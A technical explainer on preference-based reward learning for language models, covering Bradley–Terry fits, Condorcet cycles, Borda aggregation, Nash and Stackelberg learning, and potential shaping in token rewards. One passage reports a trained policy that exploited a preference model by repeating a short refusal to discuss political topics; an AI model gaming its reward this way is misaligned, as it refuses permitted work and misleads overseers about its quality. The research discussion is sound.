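| Model | Stages that use preferences | Stages that use checkers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model and reinforcement learning | None |
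| Tülu 3 | Training on about 1 million preference pairs | Final reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Final reinforcement learning, for general qualities | Main reinforcement learning on reasoning, and part of the final stage |
| Mellum 2 | None in reinforcement learning | All reinforcement learning |

Mellum 2's developers did not need preferences because a program could check the answer to every prompt they used. They also wanted to avoid a reward model whose noise might dominate training.

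*Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a separate stage of reinforcement learning on a reward model but collects no new human judgements. Its developers took prompts from a public preference dataset. During training, they ignored the human choices in that dataset and scored the language model's new responses with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The preferences that shape the language model are therefore the ones other developers had used to train Skywork.

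Many 2026 recipes also train separate specialist models, then combine them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the specialists' outputs. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4. Training the specialists separately lets developers choose whether to use checkers or preferences for each skill.

A direct comparison suggests that preferences remain useful because training with checkers does less to improve open-ended responses. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four ways, some with checkers and some with reward models. All four versions improved by similar amounts on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, even one trained on chat prompts with a reward model and no reference answers. On open-ended tasks, the versions trained with checkers stayed far behind those trained with reward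 models. Language models judged these tasks, and the gap persisted when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. The gap is therefore less likely to be specific to one judge, but human readers might still judge the responses differently.

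## Whether any reward can represent the preferences

A reward model gives every response a number, regardless of what the labellers chose. Whether those numbers represent the preferences depends on what developers use them for. The table lists four possible uses, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| What the score must do | What the preferences must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Reproduce a ranking of responses | Completeness and transitivity |
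| Reproduce the probability of each choice | Bradley–Terry consistency on every triple of responses |
| Rank random policies by their expected score | The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms |
| Add up over steps | Nothing more if states store the full history, otherwise a further axiom |

### Rankings and choice probabilities

For a finite set of responses, a score that reproduces the ranking exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two responses, labellers either prefer one or are indifferent. Transitivity means that if they like $a$ at least as much as $b$, and $b$ at least as much as $c$, they like $a$ at least as much as $c$. The labellers in the previous section who refused to weigh correctness against politeness violated completeness. If they had been indifferent between "Yes" and "No sir", the two could have shared a score.

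Reproducing choice probabilities takes more. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores, so the log-odds around any three responses must cancel:

$$\log\frac{\mathcal{P}(a \succ b)}{\mathcal{P}(b \succ a)} + \log\frac{\mathcal{P}(b \succ c)}{\mathcal{P}(c \succ b)} + \log\frac{\mathcal{P}(c \succ a)}{\mathcal{P}(a \succ c)} = 0.$$

In the running example, the log-odds are 1 for "Yes sir" over "Yes" and 1 for "Yes" over "No sir", so they must be 2 for "Yes sir" over "No sir". If the log-odds were instead 1 for every pair, labellers would choose the better response 73.1% of the time, however large the difference in quality. Their majority choices would still rank the responses consistently, but no scores could reproduce these probabilities, because the log-odds around the cycle of three pairs would sum to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ instead of 0. The best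 Bradley–Terry fit predicts about 66% for neighbouring responses and 80% for the best against the worst.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the largest such sum over all triples the "triangle defect". They prove that any set of scores has an error of at least a third of the defect in at least one log-odds, and that some set has no error larger than the defect. Checking triples is therefore enough to tell how well a reward could fit.

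### Random policies

A language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses, and RLHF compares policies by their expected score. A ranking of responses doesn't determine which policy has the higher expected score. Suppose one policy always writes "Yes" and another writes "Yes sir" or "No" with equal probability. If "Yes sir", "Yes" and "No" score 3, 2 and 0, the second policy has an expected score of 1.5, lower than the first policy's 2. If they score 10, 2 and 0, the second policy has the higher expected score, 5, although the ranking of responses hasn't changed.

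Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences over lotteries. A score whose expected value reproduces these preferences exists if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared.
- Transitivity: the comparisons contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.
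- Continuity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ at least as good as $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Continuity turns a ranking into numbers. If "Yes sir" scores 3 and "No" scores 0, and a labeller finds "Yes" exactly as good as a two-thirds chance of "Yes sir" and a one-third chance of "No", then "Yes" must score 2.

Labellers normally compare two texts, so preference data contain no choices between lotteries. Bradley–Terry scores are estimated from how often labellers choose one text over another, but developers use them as if they described attitudes to gambles. This is an additional assumption, which a good fit to the choice probabilities does not confirm.

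Some reasonable goals violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained problems, where the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another within a limit. For example, developers might want the most helpful policy that is rude at most 10% of the time. They prefer a policy that always writes a polite, mediocre response to one that always writes a rude, excellent response. Now suppose each policy is used only 5% of the time, and the polite, mediocre response is given the other 95%. The mixture containing the rude response is within the limit and more helpful on average, so the developers now prefer it, a reversal that no single score can produce.

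Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky found that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from how they pursue them. The reply works for a designer who can state a goal after reflection. It is weaker for preference learning, where the labellers' behaviour is the only evidence of the goal.

### Rewards that add up

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated, states that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If the four axioms hold and the reward may depend on the full history, Bowling and colleagues point out that the sum is easy to arrange. Let $u(h)$ be the score of a history $h$, and reward each new step $t$ with the change it causes:

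$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

When the rewards along a trajectory are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the score of the complete history minus that of the starting point. The token-level process permits this reward because each state in the prefix tree stores the history. PPO's reward at the end token is the special case in which $u$ is zero for every unfinished response. Requiring rewards to be additive therefore doesn't restrict how single responses can be scored.

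A reward defined on states and actions can fail to represent the preferences when the state leaves out part of the prefix, as with the one-token window discussed earlier. Suppose labellers prefer "Yes, sir" to "Yes, pal" but prefer "No, pal" to "No, sir". With that window, both prefixes lead to the same state after the comma, so the reward for "sir" would have to be both higher and lower than the reward for "pal".

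Bowling and colleagues identify the axiom that rules out such cases. In its undiscounted form, it considers two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ that occur with equal probability, and requires indifference about which of them has an extra step $t$ placed in front:

$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot h_1) + \tfrac12 h_2 \;\sim\; \tfrac12 (t \cdot h_2) + \tfrac12 h_1.$$

This axiom and the other four are together necessary and sufficient for the preferences to be represented by a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. The general version includes a discount factor that can differ between steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. If an earlier step never changes which continuation is better, the utility is a reward for each step plus a multiple of the later return. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

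In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that ignores everything before the current step. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

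One of their counterexamples has two states with the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Suppose an episode passes through each state once, and action $a$ earns $r(a)$ in one state and $q(a)$ in the other. The acceptable policies earn $r(1)+q(2)$ and $r(2)+q(1)$, and the unacceptable ones earn $r(1)+q(1)$ and $r(2)+q(2)$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Storing the history in the state solves this, because the later state splits in two and the reward for the later action can depend on the earlier one.

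Storing the history doesn't help if the two choices are made in responses to different prompts. Suppose developers accept either British or American spelling, provided that the model uses the same one for every user. Each response starts from its own prompt, so the expected reward is again a sum of separate terms. The same calculation shows that no reward for single responses can express this goal, even one that represents the developers' preferences about individual responses. The goal also violates independence.

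Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which policies differ only in states they never reach. If two models always begin with "Yes", no reward can distinguish them by what they would have written after "No". Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce.

### The Condorcet cycle

Transitivity can fail even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose three labellers read three explanations of why the sky is blue: $a$ is short, $b$ is detailed and $c$ is funny.

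| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a \succ b \succ c$ |
| 2 | $b \succ c \succ a$ |
| 3 | $c \succ a \succ b$ |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer $a$ to $b$, annotators 1 and 2 prefer $b$ to $c$, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer $c$ to $a$. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. No response beats every other response by a majority, so there is no Condorcet winner.

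If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model assigns equal scores and predicts 50% for every comparison. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as random guessing, whereas predicting the true probabilities would give 0.637. The triangle defect is $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$.

Equal scores can be fair. Suppose each annotator values the three responses at 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference. Each response then has a total value of 3, so the tie correctly reflects their average values. But if annotator 1 valued $a$ at 10, $a$ would have by far the highest total, even though the annotators' rankings would be the same.

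*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that the fit also depends on which pairs the developers collect. If the data contain only $a$ against $b$ and $b$ against $c$, the model ranks $a$ first and predicts that 80% of annotators prefer $a$ to $c$, when only a third do. Leaving out a different pair would put a different response first.

### How often cycles occur

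Pásztor and colleagues measured cycles in a model of preferences built from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one scorer for each attribute and gave each one vote, counting simpler and shorter responses as better. For every prompt in the validation set, they compared all pairs of 20 responses. The majority preferences contained at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts.

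Most of the rankings were still close to transitive. Twenty responses form 1,140 triples, and a single cyclic triple is enough for a prompt to count as having a cycle. If a coin flip decided every pair, a prompt would have 285 cyclic triples on average. In the data, 43% of prompts had no cycles, and another 33% had between one and nine cycles of any length.

The preference model is also a doubtful substitute for people. On held-out data, the scorers' accuracy ranged from 59% for coherence to 78% for verbosity. One policy trained with a standard reward-based algorithm ended up repeating a refusal to discuss political topics. The preference model still ranked it above the starting model 59% of the time, mainly because the refusal was short and simple.

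Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier work that observed intransitive choices among people and among language models acting as judges. These observations show that cycles occur but don't measure how common they are. A raw count would be hard to interpret because noise alone produces cycles. Labellers who follow a ranking but choose the better response only 73.1% of the time would create a cycle in about 20% of triples if they judged each pair once. Researchers need repeated judgements of the same pairs to distinguish real intransitivity from noise.

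### What a single reward does with disagreement

In preference learning, "hidden context" means anything that influences a labeller's choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the labeller is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2024 that RLHF handles hidden context using a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

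The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that each response can have any score. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ z)\big].$$

The right side is the Borda score, and the left side is the average win rate the model predicts. The left side increases with $\hat r(y)$, so responses with higher Borda scores receive higher rewards.

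This can overrule a majority. Suppose three of five annotators rank $a \succ b \succ c$ and the other two rank $b \succ c \succ a$. Response $a$ beats both others by three to two, but $b$ has a higher average win rate, 70% compared with 60%, because everyone prefers $b$ to $c$. With the score of $c$ set to zero, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for $a$ and 1.55 for $b$, so the reward model predicts that only 42% prefer $a$ to $b$. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority.

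The rule can be a sensible compromise, but developers rarely choose it deliberately. Small changes to the data also change the winner:

- Removing $c$ from the comparisons puts $a$ first, even though nobody's opinion of $a$ or $b$ has changed.
- Replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label also puts $a$ first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this.
- Adding near-copies of a response can alter the scores of the others. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this is likely in practice. One remedy gives responses in crowded regions less weight, but developers must then decide which responses count as similar.

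Real reward models can't assign every response an arbitrary score, because one network scores them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for linear rewards on fixed features, training can even reverse a unanimous preference. The shared parameters have to fit all comparisons at once, so training may put the unanimous pair in the wrong order to fit other comparisons that affect the loss more.

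Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that disagreement shouldn't be treated as noise at all, since people can legitimately want different levels of detail or formality. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of desirable conditions, but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF. The example of the five annotators shows more narrowly, without the theorem, that someone has to decide whether $a$ or $b$ should win.

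### Why pairwise data can't identify annotator types

Developers might hope to recover the different groups from the comparisons and then decide how to treat them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show with two small populations that this is impossible in general:

| Population | Rankings |
|---|---|
| A | One third each: $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ a \succ c$ and $c \succ a \succ b$ |
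| B | Two thirds $a \succ b \succ c$, one third $c \succ b \succ a$ |

In both populations, two thirds prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $a$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$. But $b$ is the favourite of a third of population A and of nobody in population B. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimates of these three probabilities more precise.

Strength of feeling is lost in the same way. Among the users from the earlier example, who are evenly split over being called "sir", "Yes sir" wins half its comparisons with "Yes", just as it would if nobody cared. Two comparisons from the same person can distinguish these cases, because people with strong tastes answer consistently and indifferent people don't. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types. It is therefore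 useful to record which annotator made each choice, and doing so takes little effort.

### Optimising preferences as a game

If no reward fits the preferences, developers can skip it. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, trains a model of the preference probabilities $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ and looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

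This is a game between two policies, each trained to write the response that labellers prefer. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. In practice, developers add a KL penalty to both sides. Lang and colleagues' method for whole conversations belongs to this family.

For the three annotators, let the policy write $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$. Its win rates against an opponent that always writes the same response are

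$$\text{against } a:\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p_c - p_b}{6}, \qquad \text{against } b:\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p_a - p_c}{6}, \qquad \text{against } c:\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p_b - p_a}{6}.$$

The three fractions add up to zero, so if one is positive, another is negative. The policy's worst-case result is therefore best when all three are zero, which happens only if it writes each response a third of the time. It then wins half the time against any opponent. A policy that always writes $a$ would win only a third of the time against $c$.

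If a Condorcet winner exists, the Nash policy always writes it. For the five annotators above, the Nash policy writes $a$, whereas maximising the fitted reward would produce $b$.

Developers can train such a policy by self-play. In the version by Swamy and colleagues, the policy generates several responses, a preference model compares them, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The algorithm still uses a reward, but the reward for a given response changes as the policy changes, because the response is compared with different ones.

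Halpern and colleagues also report a theoretical argument for the Nash policy. Suppose each labeller has a private reward between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry choices with sharpness $\eta$. A policy's ratio is the best achievable average reward divided by the policy's own average reward, so lower is better. With one comparison per labeller, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The Nash policy achieves this limit, but maximising the fitted reward can give a ratio of $\eta$ or worse.

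### Objections to the Nash policy

Pásztor and colleagues object that when no response is preferred by a majority over every other, the solution is random, which is undesirable if users need consistent answers. In the example, a user who asks the same question three times might get three different styles of explanation. Language models sample their responses anyway, so the randomness matters less for style than for medical or legal advice.

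When a majority does exist, a Nash policy can ignore the minority. Kim and colleagues note that if 50.1% of labellers prefer one of two responses, an unregularised Nash policy writes it every time, just as a reward-maximising policy does. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study the case where users can choose the best of $k$ samples. The Nash policy may produce $k$ copies of the majority's favourite, so extra samples don't help the minority. In the worst case, its win rate against a single-response opponent stays close to 50% for every $k$.

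Cai and Zheng prove that the best possible guarantee with $k$ samples is $k/(k+1)$, which is 90% for nine samples. Their method achieves this with a game in which each of $k+1$ players tries to write a response that the user prefers to all the others' responses. With $k=1$, this is ordinary Nash learning.

Koriyama and Liang argue that the worst-case objective is too pessimistic. A deployed model doesn't face an opponent that searches for the response most likely to beat it, and guarding against one may lower average quality. The Nash policy also shares a limitation with reward models. It depends only on pairwise probabilities, so it can't distinguish between Kim and colleagues' two populations.

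### The Stackelberg variant

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which the players take turns. A leader writes a response, then a follower reads it and tries to write a better one. The leader chooses the response that does best against the follower's attempt.

With equal numbers of the three annotators, the follower answers $a$ with $c$, $b$ with $a$, and $c$ with $b$. The leader wins a third of the time whatever it writes, so it is indifferent. The differences between the methods are clearer if annotator types 1, 2 and 3 make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population. The majorities still form a cycle, and without a KL penalty the methods give these policies:

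| Method | Equal shares | Shares of 40%, 35% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise a fitted reward | Three-way tie | Always $b$ |
| Nash | One third each | $a$ 50%, $b$ 20%, $c$ 30% |
| Stackelberg leader | Three-way tie | Always $a$ |

The Nash policy is least likely to produce the response with the highest fitted reward. Its probabilities also don't match the groups' sizes, since 35% of annotators rank $b$ first but only 25% rank $c$ first.

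The follower is useful when users ask for another attempt. With equal shares, a user has a 56% chance of receiving their favourite within two draws from the Nash policy, and a 70% chance within three. With the leader and follower, the chances are 67% and 100%, because the follower moves through the cycle without repeating a response.

In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the leader tied with a Nash-trained model. The follower's revisions beat the Nash-trained model's responses 59% of the time and the reward-trained model's 66% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of what people would prefer, because the judge was the same five-scorer preference model used in training and the reward-trained model had collapsed into a refusal.

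A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares responses. After an adjustment for length, the leader won 35% of comparisons and the follower, which revises the leader's response, won 45%. However, the follower was less accurate on a test of following precise instructions, scoring 62% compared with the leader's 72%.

### The Markov-chain variant

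Koriyama and Liang also generate each response from the previous one, but without a game. Their method moves from response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$K(y' \mid y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\exp\big(U(y, y')\big),$$

where $U(y,y')$ is larger the more labellers prefer $y'$ to $y$. Repeating the step leads to a stable distribution over responses, which serves as the trained policy. For the three annotators and a uniform reference policy, it is again one third each. If each step always moves to the response that most annotators prefer to the current one, a user needs an average of two draws to reach their favourite, compared with three for independent draws from the Nash policy.

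If $U$ is the log-odds of the preference and the triangle defect is zero, the Markov chain, the regularised Nash policy and RLHF all give the same policy. When the defect is small, the Markov chain and the Nash policy make nearly the same correction to RLHF, and two rounds of updates are enough to make most of it. A simulation with 20 possible responses matched this prediction closely. Developers could therefore estimate the defect before choosing a method, by asking many labellers to compare all three pairs in a sample of triples of responses.

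## How far preferences determine the reward

Suppose the problems of the previous section don't arise, so all labellers share one latent reward and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Even if developers knew the exact probability of every choice between two complete responses to the same prompt, they could recover only part of the reward.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. A reward is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, and partially identifiable if a limited set of rewards fits. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same result in use, such as the same best policy.

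### Scores for complete responses

In the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Perfect data therefore determine the difference in score between any two responses to the same prompt but, as Liu and colleagues note, nothing else about the scores. In the running example, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the same choice probabilities as 13, 12, 11 and 10.

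Labellers never compare responses to different prompts, so the rewards for each prompt include their own unknown additive constant. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about the sky and 2 to a poem, the comparisons provide no evidence that the answer is better than the poem.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that comparisons identify differences only among the responses they cover. If labellers compared "Yes sir" only with "Yes", and "No sir" only with "No", the data would contain no information about whether "Yes" is better than "No". The scores of two responses are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them.

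### Potential shaping

The token-level process needs a reward for each token, and many token rewards add up to the same scores. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described the relevant family of changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to speed up learning by giving an agent extra rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. Their solution was to choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and to add its change at each step:

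$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (1999) proves that the set of optimal policies never changes when the added reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, where the potential is any function of the state. Any other added reward that depends on the transition can make a worse policy optimal in some decision process. The only further change that always preserves the optimal policies is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

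With $\gamma = 1$, the additions along a trajectory cancel except at its two ends, leaving $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$. All responses to a prompt share the same start but can end in different states, so this difference can vary between responses. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the agent's actions.

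*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) breaks this rule by leaving nonzero potentials at the ends of episodes. It gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same to have a stronger effect on learning speed.

### The proof for the prefix tree

Comparisons between complete responses determine the token reward exactly up to potential shaping. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two token rewards for responses to a prompt $x$, and write $sa$ for the prefix $s$ followed by the token $a$.

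**Claim.** $r$ and $r'$ give the same Bradley–Terry probability for every pair of complete responses to $x$ if and only if there is a potential $\Phi$ with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(sa) - \Phi(s)$$

for every unfinished prefix $s$ and token $a$, and $\Phi$ has the same value $c$ at all of the prompt's endings.

*Shaping preserves the preferences.* When we sum the equation along a response $y$, the intermediate potentials cancel, so $R'(y) = R(y) + c - \Phi(x)$. The return of every response to $x$ changes by the same amount, so the differences between returns, and therefore the choice probabilities, stay the same.

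*Equal preferences imply shaping.* The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal differences between returns. Hence $R'(y) - R(y)$ is the same number $k$ for every response. Now define $\Phi(s)$ as the sum of $r' - r$ along the path from $x$ to $s$. This is well defined because only one path leads to each prefix. Adding one more token $a$ increases the sum by $r'(s,a) - r(s,a)$, which is the required equation. At the end of a response, the sum is $R'(y) - R(y) = k$, so all endings share the value $k$. ∎

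Without the condition on the endings, the claim would be empty, because the running sum in the second half of the proof gives a potential for any two token rewards on a tree. Rafailov and colleagues define token rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, without mentioning endings. Taken literally, this definition would make all token rewards for a language model equivalent. Their theorem about preferences avoids this because it sets the value of every terminal state to zero.

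Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite process with a discount factor below 1, whether or not its states form a tree. They allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, so the same constant applies to every starting state. When labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant.

### Two token rewards with the same preferences

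In the running example, the end-token reward gives the whole score at the end token, as PPO does. The word reward gives 2 for "Yes", 1 for "sir" and 0 for everything else. Both produce the returns 3, 2, 1 and 0. The potential that turns the end-token reward into the word reward is 2 at "Yes", 3 at "Yes sir", 1 at "No sir", and 0 at the prompt, at "No" and at all four endings.

| Token | End-token reward | Change in $\Phi$ | Word reward |
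|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| "sir" after "Yes" | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| end after "Yes sir" | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| end after "Yes" | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "sir" after "No" | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| end after "No sir" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| end after "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards predict that labellers choose "Yes sir" over "Yes" 73.1% of the time, and they make the same predictions for the other five pairs. If the potential at the end of "Yes sir" were −2 instead of 0, its return would be 1, and the prediction would fall to 26.9%.

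The tree has eight token rewards, and the comparisons fix three differences between returns. That leaves five free numbers, one for each state in which the model still has to choose a token. Each number is the potential of a prefix, and changing it shifts the prefix's value $V$. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping changes the $Q$ of every action in a state by the same amount as $V$, so the advantages stay the same. Comparisons therefore determine how much better one next token is than another under a given policy, but not how much of the return the model has already received by that point.

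Rafailov and colleagues find the same freedom in a language model's logits. Adding one number to every logit in a state leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and if the logits are read as $Q$ values, that number acts as a potential.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

With exact optimisation and no discounting, the choice among these rewards makes no difference. Switching from one to another changes every policy's expected return on a given prompt by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This still holds with a KL penalty, because the constant cancels when dividing by the normalising factor $Z(x)$. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant.

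### Discounting, imperfect critics and changed transitions

Now set the discount factor to 0.5, so that each token's reward counts half as much as the one before it:

| Response | End-token reward | Word reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes sir | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Yes | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 |
| No sir | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

The best response is now "Yes" under the end-token reward and "Yes sir" under the word reward, although both rewards fit the preferences perfectly. The potential cancelled in unweighted sums, but not when later terms have smaller weights.

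A factor of 0.5 is extreme, but milder discounting has the same effect on longer texts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the reward given at the end token, a response that scores 3 ranks below one that scores 2 if it is at least 41 tokens longer. Discounting also makes the unknown constant for each prompt matter. Subtracting 3 from all four scores in the example changes no preference, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ the end-token reward then gives 0 for "Yes sir" and −0.5 for "Yes", which reverses their order. These problems are a good reason to train language models without discounting.

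A second problem is that PPO can compute different advantages from the two rewards when its critic is imperfect. With an exact critic, the advantages are the same. Suppose the critic is untrained and outputs zero for every prefix, and that $\lambda = 0$, so each token's advantage estimate is its own reward. Under the end-token reward, "Yes" and "No" both get 0, and the model learns nothing about its first word. Under the word reward, "Yes" gets 2 and "No" gets 0.

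Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn $Q$ values, an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with $Q$ values based on the potential. Choosing how to divide a score among the tokens is thus like choosing a critic's initial value estimates. A good division speeds up learning, so researchers have developed methods for choosing one.

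The third problem arises when the transitions change. Suppose developers lower the length limit in the example to two tokens, which cuts off "Yes sir" before its end token. The end-token reward gives the cut-off text 0, so "Yes" is the best response with a reward of 2, whereas the word reward gives the cut-off text 3, which makes it the best. The comparisons don't show which reward is right, because labellers never judged a cut-off response. In terms of potentials, the new limit turned "Yes sir" into an ending with a potential of 3.

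Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward learned from demonstrations can fit the original process perfectly and still have any expected value at all for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. They suggest combining data from several processes to reduce the ambiguity. For language models, this could mean collecting judgements under the length limits and tools that the deployed model will have.

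### What noise reveals

Skalse and colleagues work out how much of the reward remains undetermined for several kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited. In the table, "noisy" means choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and "noiseless" means the labeller always chooses the higher return. Potentials are zero at all terminal states, and rewards for transitions that can never occur are undetermined in every row.

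| Data | What remains free |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every complete trajectory | Potentials that are zero at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potentials with one value at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least potentials with one value at every start, and the scale |
| Noiseless comparisons of all fragments | At least the scale, and sometimes more |
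| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Potentials with one value at every start, and the scale |

Even if a labeller gave each complete response its exact score, that score could still be divided among the response's tokens in different ways, as the first row shows. Replacing exact scores with noisy comparisons loses only a constant.

Noisy comparisons also reveal more than noiseless ones. A labeller who always chose the higher return would make the same choices with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as with scores of 100, 2, 1 and 0. But a labeller who makes Bradley–Terry errors would choose "Yes" over "Yes sir" 27% of the time in the first case and practically never in the second. A ranking is enough to find the best response to a prompt, but with a KL penalty developers also need the sizes of the differences between scores. For $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that writes all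 four responses equally often, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 lead to a policy that writes "Yes sir" 64% of the time. Doubling the scores keeps the ranking but raises this to 86%.

Demonstrations have the same limit as comparisons of complete responses. Suppose an expert writes each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. In the example, the expert writes the four responses 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the time. The ratios between these frequencies determine the differences between returns, as the labellers' choices do, but not how each return is divided among tokens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that observed choices determine a person's utility only up to a potential, given the transitions and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen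 and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results for demonstrations to processes with infinitely many states and actions.

### The scale depends on the assumed noise

In the table, noisy comparisons fix the scale of the reward, but only because the theorem takes the amount of noise as known. A more general form of the model includes a sharpness $\eta$:

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[R(y) - R(z)]\big).$$

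Preference data determine only the product of $\eta$ and the difference in reward between two responses. If labellers choose "Yes sir" over "Yes" 73.1% of the time, the difference could be 1 with $\eta = 1$, or 10 with $\eta = 0.1$. Developers set $\eta = 1$ by convention, so a difference of 1 means that labellers choose the higher-reward response 73.1% of the time.

The reward inferred from people's choices depends on the shape of the noise as well as its amount. The table shows what two choice frequencies imply about the reward under three assumptions: the Bradley–Terry model, the version in which people choose at random 10% of the time, and a version in which each response's score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

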